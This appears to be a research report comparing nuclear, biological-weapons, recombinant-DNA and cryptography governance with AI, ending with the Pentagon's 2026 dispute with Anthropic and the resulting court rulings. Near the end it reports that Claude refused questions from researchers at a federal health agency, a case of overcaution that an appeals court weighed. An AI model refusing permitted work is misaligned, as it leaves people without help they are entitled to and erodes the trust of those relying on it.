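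Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and months before he saw any American proposal, Stalin had set up a special committee to build a bomb, which is another reason to doubt that better terms would have saved the plan. Nothing he did suggests that he intended to bargain the programme away, though he may have. Baruch's changes probably made a very unlikely agreement impossible. This conclusion is tentative because historians have had much better access to American records than to Soviet ones.

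Government ownership did help in one respect, because it let Truman offer to transfer the country's atomic plants to an international body without having to persuade shareholders. But the plants went on producing material for bombs while diplomats discussed the offer.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet test, some scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The AEC sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of eminent scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October 1949 the committee advised unanimously against the programme. Most members thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its only use would be to kill civilians on an enormous scale. They believed the existing atomic stockpile was enough to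 deter a Soviet attack, even one with hydrogen bombs.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that the United States should invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The pledge needed no inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb before relying on it, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from a distance. This dealt with part of the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, since neither side would have had to open its territory first.

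Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed a crash programme. Truman nevertheless announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they had said yes. The United States tested its first in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings on charges that included his opposition to the weapon.

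Truman's critics have to account for the Soviet programme, which was already under way. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the committee's advice did not depend on Stalin's goodwill, because its members argued that the United States could safely wait and respond to a Soviet test while its atomic bombs deterred an attack. The American physicist Herbert York, who worked on the hydrogen bomb, came to think they were right. Whoever was right, the best-informed safety advice had little power. A majority of the agency's leaders and all of the scientific advisers who met that October opposed the American programme, but it went ahead within three months.

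### Safety gains

Some of the most useful safety measures came from inside the weapons programme. In late 1960 members of Congress visited American bases in Europe and were alarmed by how few guards stood between allied forces and American bombs. Engineers at Sandia, an AEC laboratory, had been working on a lock that would keep a weapon from detonating without a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. They made unauthorised use harder without reducing the number of weapons or their military value, which helps explain why the armed forces eventually accepted them. But the navy's submarine missiles had no comparable device until the 1990s.

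A government could also see an advantage in its rival having such locks, and American officials described the idea openly in the 1960s partly so that the Soviets would hear it. Sharing the technology itself was difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that complex safety technologies are hard to explain without close technical cooperation, which exposes sensitive details of the weapons.

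The partial test ban protected people's health but did not stop weapons development. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. They could do this quickly because their governments owned all the bombs and no private company had to agree. But they continued testing underground, and most American tests took place after the ban.

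The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, probably did more to limit the danger. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty was possible because the superpowers could already destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping others out. This explanation is discouraging for anyone who hopes for early control of AI, because the two governments agreed only after both had large arsenals, and the treaty placed few limits on them.

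### What the four tests show

Judged by who could stop the weapons work, the atomic energy programme was military, though civilians managed it. Outside the president's chain of command, only Congress could have stopped the work, by refusing to fund it, and Congress usually wanted more weapons. The courts had no practical role. The AEC could advise the president and, for a few years, withhold bombs from the military, but it could not refuse to make them.

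The record on sharing safety findings is poor. In March 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini was about two and a half times as powerful as expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The AEC kept the details of the bomb secret, so much of what the public first learned came from Japanese scientists who examined the boat and its crew. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but his assessment became public only in 2013.

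The AEC also withheld findings about civilian reactors, which military secrecy could not justify. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating them. Two years later, its own safety advisers said there was not enough evidence that a reactor proposed near Detroit would be safe there. The commission approved construction anyway and at first refused to publish the advice. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave reactor safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons factories went to another agency, which supervised itself as the AEC had. In 1989 federal agents raided one of the factories, Rocky Flats in Colorado, on suspicion of environmental crimes.

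Most of the money went to weapons and the means of delivering them. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998) estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. Building the warheads took only about 7% of this. Missiles, bombers and submarines cost far more, so the agency that owned the technology was a small part of the military effort that came to depend on it. Staffing suggests slightly more attention to safety, since Sandia had skilled engineers who spent their careers preventing accidents.

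Atomic energy is an unusually easy case for testing what happens when a rival threat fades, because the threat faded more than once. The programme continued after Germany dropped out of the race in the 1940s and after the missile gap disappeared in 1961, but it shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 3,700 in 2023. This large reduction counts against the idea that a military programme can never shrink, but it came more than 40 years after the race began, and the laboratories and several thousand warheads remained.

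### Technological lock-in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* argues that people accepted the danger of the bomb only once giving it up had become difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. By the 1960s, alliances, military careers and whole towns depended on nuclear weapons.

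Political leaders then have a reason to wait, because the risk in any one year seems small. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, a president who served eight years would face about an 8% chance of war, but the chance over a century would be about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how each government could accept the risk during its own term even though war would probably come under a later one. Surveys during the Cold War found that many Americans thought a nuclear war could kill them, yet few named it among the country's most important problems. They tended to see it as distant, or as something they could do nothing about.

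Lock-in can be reversed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. But none of these countries was a great power whose allies relied on its weapons for protection, so their disarmament is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do with AI systems that had become central to their defence.

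AI may also differ from nuclear weapons in how long the danger lasts. Nuclear deterrence is dangerous for as long as it continues, whereas some researchers expect the danger from superintelligence to pass once people have learned to control it. If they are right, a government would have to be careful only for a limited period and would not need to give up a weapon it had relied on for decades. But each new model might need new methods of control, and then the danger would keep returning.

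### How far the comparison with AI goes

Atomic energy and AI are most alike in how governments behave. In both cases, scientists warned of a technology that could transform war, officials had poor information about a rival, and secrecy limited who could object. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the early nuclear years are a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how people made decisions instead of drawing lessons mainly from the outcome. The treatment of the Franck Report and of the advice on the hydrogen bomb is more instructive here than the failure of the Baruch Plan, because it shows what happened to scientists' advice inside a state programme.

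The largest difference between atomic energy and AI is private ownership. The American government built the atomic industry itself, so nobody had to be bought out and few investors were waiting to sell reactors. AI companies already have customers, shareholders and staff who can leave for a competitor. This makes a complete takeover harder, and a president could not offer to hand the technology to an international authority as Truman did. AI companies also have income from customers other than the armed forces, which weapons factories never had. That income could help them refuse military work, or it could give them their own reasons to hurry.

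AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it can be copied. A spy who steals the design of a bomb still needs plutonium, which takes large factories to produce, but stolen model weights are already the finished product. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reviews the work of the philosopher Toby Ord. Based on Soviet spying at Los Alamos, he expects that even wartime security would give an AI project only a short lead over its rivals, so developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build the most powerful systems.

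Some researchers see computer chips as AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Both are physical, and only a few suppliers can make the most advanced chips. But chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and controlling them does nothing about model weights that have already leaked. Inspectors could treat an unexplained stock of weapons-grade uranium as a warning because it had few civilian uses, but a large data centre may be used either to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

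Zaidi and Dafoe add another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects whether a government would ever slow down. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional nuclear weapons are much less valuable, and the limits the superpowers later accepted on their arsenals depended on that. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful to an army.

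## What happened in biology and cryptography?

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Within about two years the Soviet government had decided to build a far larger one. Each government fully controlled its own programme, so government control can't explain why only one stopped. In the 1970s civilian biologists and cryptographers made discoveries that alarmed officials. Civilians mostly stayed in charge of both fields.

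### Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years the government destroyed its whole stockpile but continued to research defences.

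Nixon acted mainly for military reasons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, and public anger about chemical weapons led to a review. His advisers concluded that germs acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect friendly troops, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, added that biological weapons were cheap, so if the United States proved that they worked, poorer countries could copy them and threaten American cities. The joint chiefs of staff wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Nixon overruled them. His decision is an early example of positive linkage, since the United States protected other countries by acting in its own interest.

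Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons too, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years later.

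The convention allows work on germs for protective or peaceful purposes and does not provide for inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. American officials accepted these weak terms partly because they thought biological weapons had so little military use that cheating would hardly matter. That belief also made the treaty easy to sign. Sears counted the treaty as one of his successes despite its weakness.

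### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had developed biological weapons since 1928. Sometime between 1969 and 1971 its leaders decided to start afresh, this time using genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The official documents are still secret. Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with scientists who were not cleared to know why the leaders made the decision, so his account of the leaders' motives is partly a reconstruction.

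The central figure in that account is Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he wanted money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that using the new biology for weapons was vital to national defence, taking as his model a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists interviewed thought he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the influence the money would bring.

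Like Szilard and Einstein, Ovchinnikov presented the technology as a weapon from the start. He probably also argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new pathogens.

Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry objected that biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. The US government had accepted much the same argument, but in Moscow Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, prevailed, and no journalist or legislator could take the sceptics' side.

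Nixon's renunciation made little difference. Foreign journalists watched the Americans destroy their stockpile. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known better, but the military intelligence service often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money. American publications may have made the exaggeration more convincing. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only some populations. A Soviet journal would rarely have printed such an idea without official approval, so Soviet officers could easily have mistaken it for American policy.

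The new programme operated largely through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian company making medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that it had about forty sites, with about half the staff working on new weapons and half on cures or antidotes. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so it was very hard for a state to tell biology's military uses from its civilian ones. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls this a problem of "dual-use distinguishability".

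Secrecy also hid accidents. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For 13 years the government blamed contaminated meat. Two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the convention. Chas (2022) dates public knowledge of the full programme to the 1990s.

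### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They hoped to use altered bacteria to produce drugs such as insulin, but feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone some experiments until they understood the risks.

About 150 people, mostly American scientists but including 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California on 24 February 1975, according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories, and scientists would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976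 and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them.

The scientists were also protecting their own freedom. According to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, lawyers at the meeting warned them that less sympathetic people would step in if they did not act. The NIH both funded and policed the research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors, and companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Local politicians provided some independent scrutiny. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work resume with extra safeguards.

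The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experiments suggested that the research was less dangerous than scientists had feared. Nobody has traced an epidemic to it. The precautions may have prevented one, but the safety record stayed just as good after the NIH removed most of them, which suggests that much of the work was never very dangerous. Asilomar therefore shows that civilians could manage a feared technology and change the rules as they learned more, but it is weaker evidence that they could contain one that was as dangerous as people first thought this one was.

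The meeting also largely avoided the subject of weapons. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says that the organisers considered biological warfare already covered by the 1972 convention. Three Soviet scientists attended and concealed their links to their country's weapons programme. In a May 1975 letter, the American organisers warned the US arms control agency that recombinant DNA could allow people to design new weapons (MIT Center for Cancer Research, 1975), and Soviet scientists were already trying to do this.

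### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government responded by greatly expanding biodefence, or protection against biological attack. Annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, and cumulative spending reached about $60 billion within roughly a decade. In 2007 Congress's auditors counted 15 laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, including at least one still being planned, up from five before the attacks. They also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories in the country.

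Many people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq of sending the anthrax letters. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific panel reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from a flask in his care but could not prove their origin by itself. If the investigators were right, the attack that justified the expansion was carried out by someone who worked in the biodefence programme.

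Supporters have good reasons for spending more on defence against deliberate attacks than past deaths alone would justify. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* summarises several: an attack can do great social and economic damage even if it kills few people, an attacker, unlike a natural disease, looks for weaknesses, and one success may encourage others to try. The money also bought smallpox vaccine for the whole population and contributed to an Ebola vaccine.

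Critics replied that every new laboratory gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter that biodefence was diverting money from more common diseases. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in the laboratory, and the university failed to report it. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about ten years, believing it was dead.

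Whether the expansion made people safer depends on how it changed the likelihood of an attack or leak and the expected deaths from each one, and nobody knows either effect well. Suppose that new drugs and vaccines reduced the expected deaths from each event by a third. The programme would still increase total expected deaths if it made such events more than one and a half times as likely. Major attacks are so rare that two decades without one provide little evidence about either effect.

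Foreign governments also had to decide whether to believe that the work was defensive. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. Two months earlier the United States had rejected a draft system of inspections for the 1972 convention, partly because inspectors might learn its biodefence secrets. Without those inspections, other countries' offensive programmes were harder to detect.

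### The National Security Agency and public cryptography

The National Security Agency dominated cryptography, the science of making codes, in the United States until the 1970s. Strong public codes would help the agency protect American messages but make foreign messages harder for it to read. In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and MIT published methods that let two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. British government mathematicians had found similar methods a few years earlier, but their agency did not disclose this until 1997.

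In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its forthcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the symposium took place anyway, though professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would provide legal support.

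The government had stronger powers over patents. George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked, and the Patent Office gave no reason, time limit or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. The government withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests.

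The NSA also tried to influence who paid for cryptography research. In 1980 it objected to two proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and offered to fund them itself. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that NSA funding would have let the agency review the work for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

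The NSA wanted a law to restrict publication, but Congress did not pass one, according to The Encryption Compendium. Nuclear physicists already worked under such a law, the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about weapons secret from its creation, even if a private citizen had worked it out. Without a similar law for cryptography, the NSA had to negotiate. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed instead that authors could send papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still publish if the appeal failed. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would become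 compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The review scheme was still running in 1996, and the National Research Council found no lasting harm to research. Wallerstein doubted that it would work as well in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal before anyone could stop it.

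The same conflict affected the codes that businesses used. In the mid-1970s the government proposed the Data Encryption Standard, based on an IBM design. The NSA probably weakened the standard by getting the key shortened from 128 bits to 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the change made a search of every key 2⁷² (nearly five billion trillion) times shorter. But the NSA also suggested changes that strengthened the standard against an attack that few outsiders then knew about.

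In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for unclassified standards to a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though the NSA kept much of its influence. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police recover the key. Almost every written comment NIST received opposed the plan. NIST adopted it anyway as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone bought the chip. Meanwhile, programmers spread strong encryption over the internet, courts began to treat computer code as speech, and companies complained that they were losing foreign sales. In 2000 the government lifted most of its export limits on commercial encryption. A year later it adopted a new encryption standard by two Belgian researchers, chosen through an open competition.

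Civilian cryptographers won the right to publish, but the NSA didn't stop trying to weaken codes. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had put a hidden weakness into another standard, which NIST withdrew the next year. The old export rules were still undermining security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the deliberately weak encryption that American companies had once built for foreign customers.

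### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could stop the work? | Who saw the safety findings? | Where did money and staff go? | What happened when the rival threat faded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | The president, who did | Mostly officials | From weapons to defence and cancer research | The United States stopped while its rival continued |
| Soviet biological weapons | Party and military leaders | A few people with special clearance | Weapons, with some work on cures | The programme grew after its rival stopped |
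| Recombinant DNA | The NIH through grants, and some cities | Scientists and the public | Civilian research | There was no rival, and the NIH relaxed rules as fears eased |
| Biodefence after 2001 | Congress and health regulators | Regulators, but often late | Vaccines, drugs and laboratories | Spending stayed high after suspicion moved to an American |
| Cryptography | Nobody, once researchers could publish | Readers of journals, except for the NSA's own findings | Universities, companies and the NSA | The government continued to seek access after the Cold War, now mainly for the police |

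The American decision of 1969 does not fit the first test well, because that test treats an independent power to stop as a sign of safety. Nixon ended the biological weapons programme even though he commanded the armed forces that would have used the weapons. A president can do this quickly when the weapon seems dispensable. But Nixon's successors could have restarted the programme just as quickly, which is one reason the convention mattered.

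Perceived military value helps explain why the American and Soviet governments diverged on biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov persuaded their superiors that genetic engineering would make them more useful. But perceived value doesn't explain everything. Codes mattered to the NSA every day, and it still lost most of its disputes with researchers. Armed forces already value AI highly, so a decision like Nixon's is unlikely unless they come to think they can do without it.

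Verification was hardest for biological weapons, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory could look alike. The NIH had an easier job because it supervised scientists who wanted grants and published their results. Under an AI agreement between rival governments, each would have to check on a hostile government, which is harder.

Private capacity made the largest difference in cryptography. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used the Data Encryption Standard, and banks objected when it planned to stop supporting them. A researcher could also invent a new code with little equipment and publish it anywhere. AI companies have customers and money, as encryption companies did, but they have less protection than cryptographers had because they train frontier models in large data centres that a government can find and shut down. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*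 (Leung, 2019) draws on the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and predicts that governments will gain control over AI, researchers will lose influence, and companies will come under pressure to serve national defence.

Outside scrutiny helped the NSA's critics too. Newspapers reported the secrecy orders, and the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy and public cryptography together in a report published that December. Soviet scientists with doubts about their programme had no such help. Scrutiny of American biodefence came too late, because Congress had funded the laboratories years before its auditors asked how many there were.

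Five cases can't show which of these factors matters most, because even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations. The cases also influenced one another, since the Soviet government was partly reacting to what it believed about the American programme. Historians choose cases like these because they ended in a treaty, a scandal or a public fight, so programmes that caused no trouble rarely appear. Secrecy distorts the sample further. A list made in 1988 would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because Pasechnik had not yet defected.

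## What has the United States military sought from AI companies?

So far the American armed forces have mostly wanted to use the best commercial AI models on their own terms, and they have not tried to own a laboratory. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress went further and asked for a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The best evidence of what the Pentagon wants comes from its dispute with Anthropic, because the lawsuits revealed emails and memos that would normally have stayed private.

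### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission used AGI to mean systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Officials would be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating under a system based on the Defense Production Act. The plan was a form of soft nationalisation, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, because the companies would stay in private hands.

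The commission's reason was rivalry with China. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often cause "shifts in the global balance of power". The recommendation doesn't mention safety, set tests that the system must pass, or give conditions for stopping the work. Critics complained that the commission had little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

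No such programme had started by May 2026, when Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's similar forecast. The nearest equivalents are more modest. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, to start the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research. The order compared the mission's urgency with the Manhattan Project's, but the mission does not aim to build AGI. A month later, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. The committee's work includes both adopting such systems and reducing their risks, but it only makes policy.

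Meanwhile, the Pentagon bought AI systems that companies had already built. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and it made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

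### Anthropic's two refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute developed, mostly from uncontested facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and cleared Anthropic to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

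Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so every other supplier faced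 the same demand.

The Pentagon held that the law should limit its use of Claude, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes. If so, the dispute was about who sets the limits, not about any planned operation. But what counts as lawful can change. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and officials can revise it without asking Congress.

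### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

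These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government needs its products. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the act allows it. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it less clearly lets officials make a company sell on terms it has refused to offer. President Biden had used the same law to demand safety information from AI developers, so a president can use it for safety or military purposes without a new vote in Congress.

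Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the phase-out. Hegseth then ordered the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the armed forces from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

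The negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded much like Anthropic's terms. But OpenAI's published wording allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against deliberately using its system to spy on Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". The main difference was that OpenAI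 relied largely on existing rules, while Anthropic thought those rules did not yet deal with what AI could do. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses a few days before OpenAI's agreement.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. One of the laws covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

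An appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The Pentagon therefore kept treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk even after Lin's ruling. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law, passed in 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority decided a supplier could be a risk under this law without hostile intent.

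The majority was concerned about how Anthropic trained Claude. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a particular military operation.

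Both examples look weaker in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military example began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor, and before the sanctions, Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The appeals court's general concern is still reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a model that may refuse an order. But testing before deployment could reveal many such refusals, and the Pentagon already tests each new model.

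The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court held that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public campaigning, had prompted the designation. Lin pointed out that Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, so publicity very probably played some part. But the refusal came first, and the campaigning was about that refusal.

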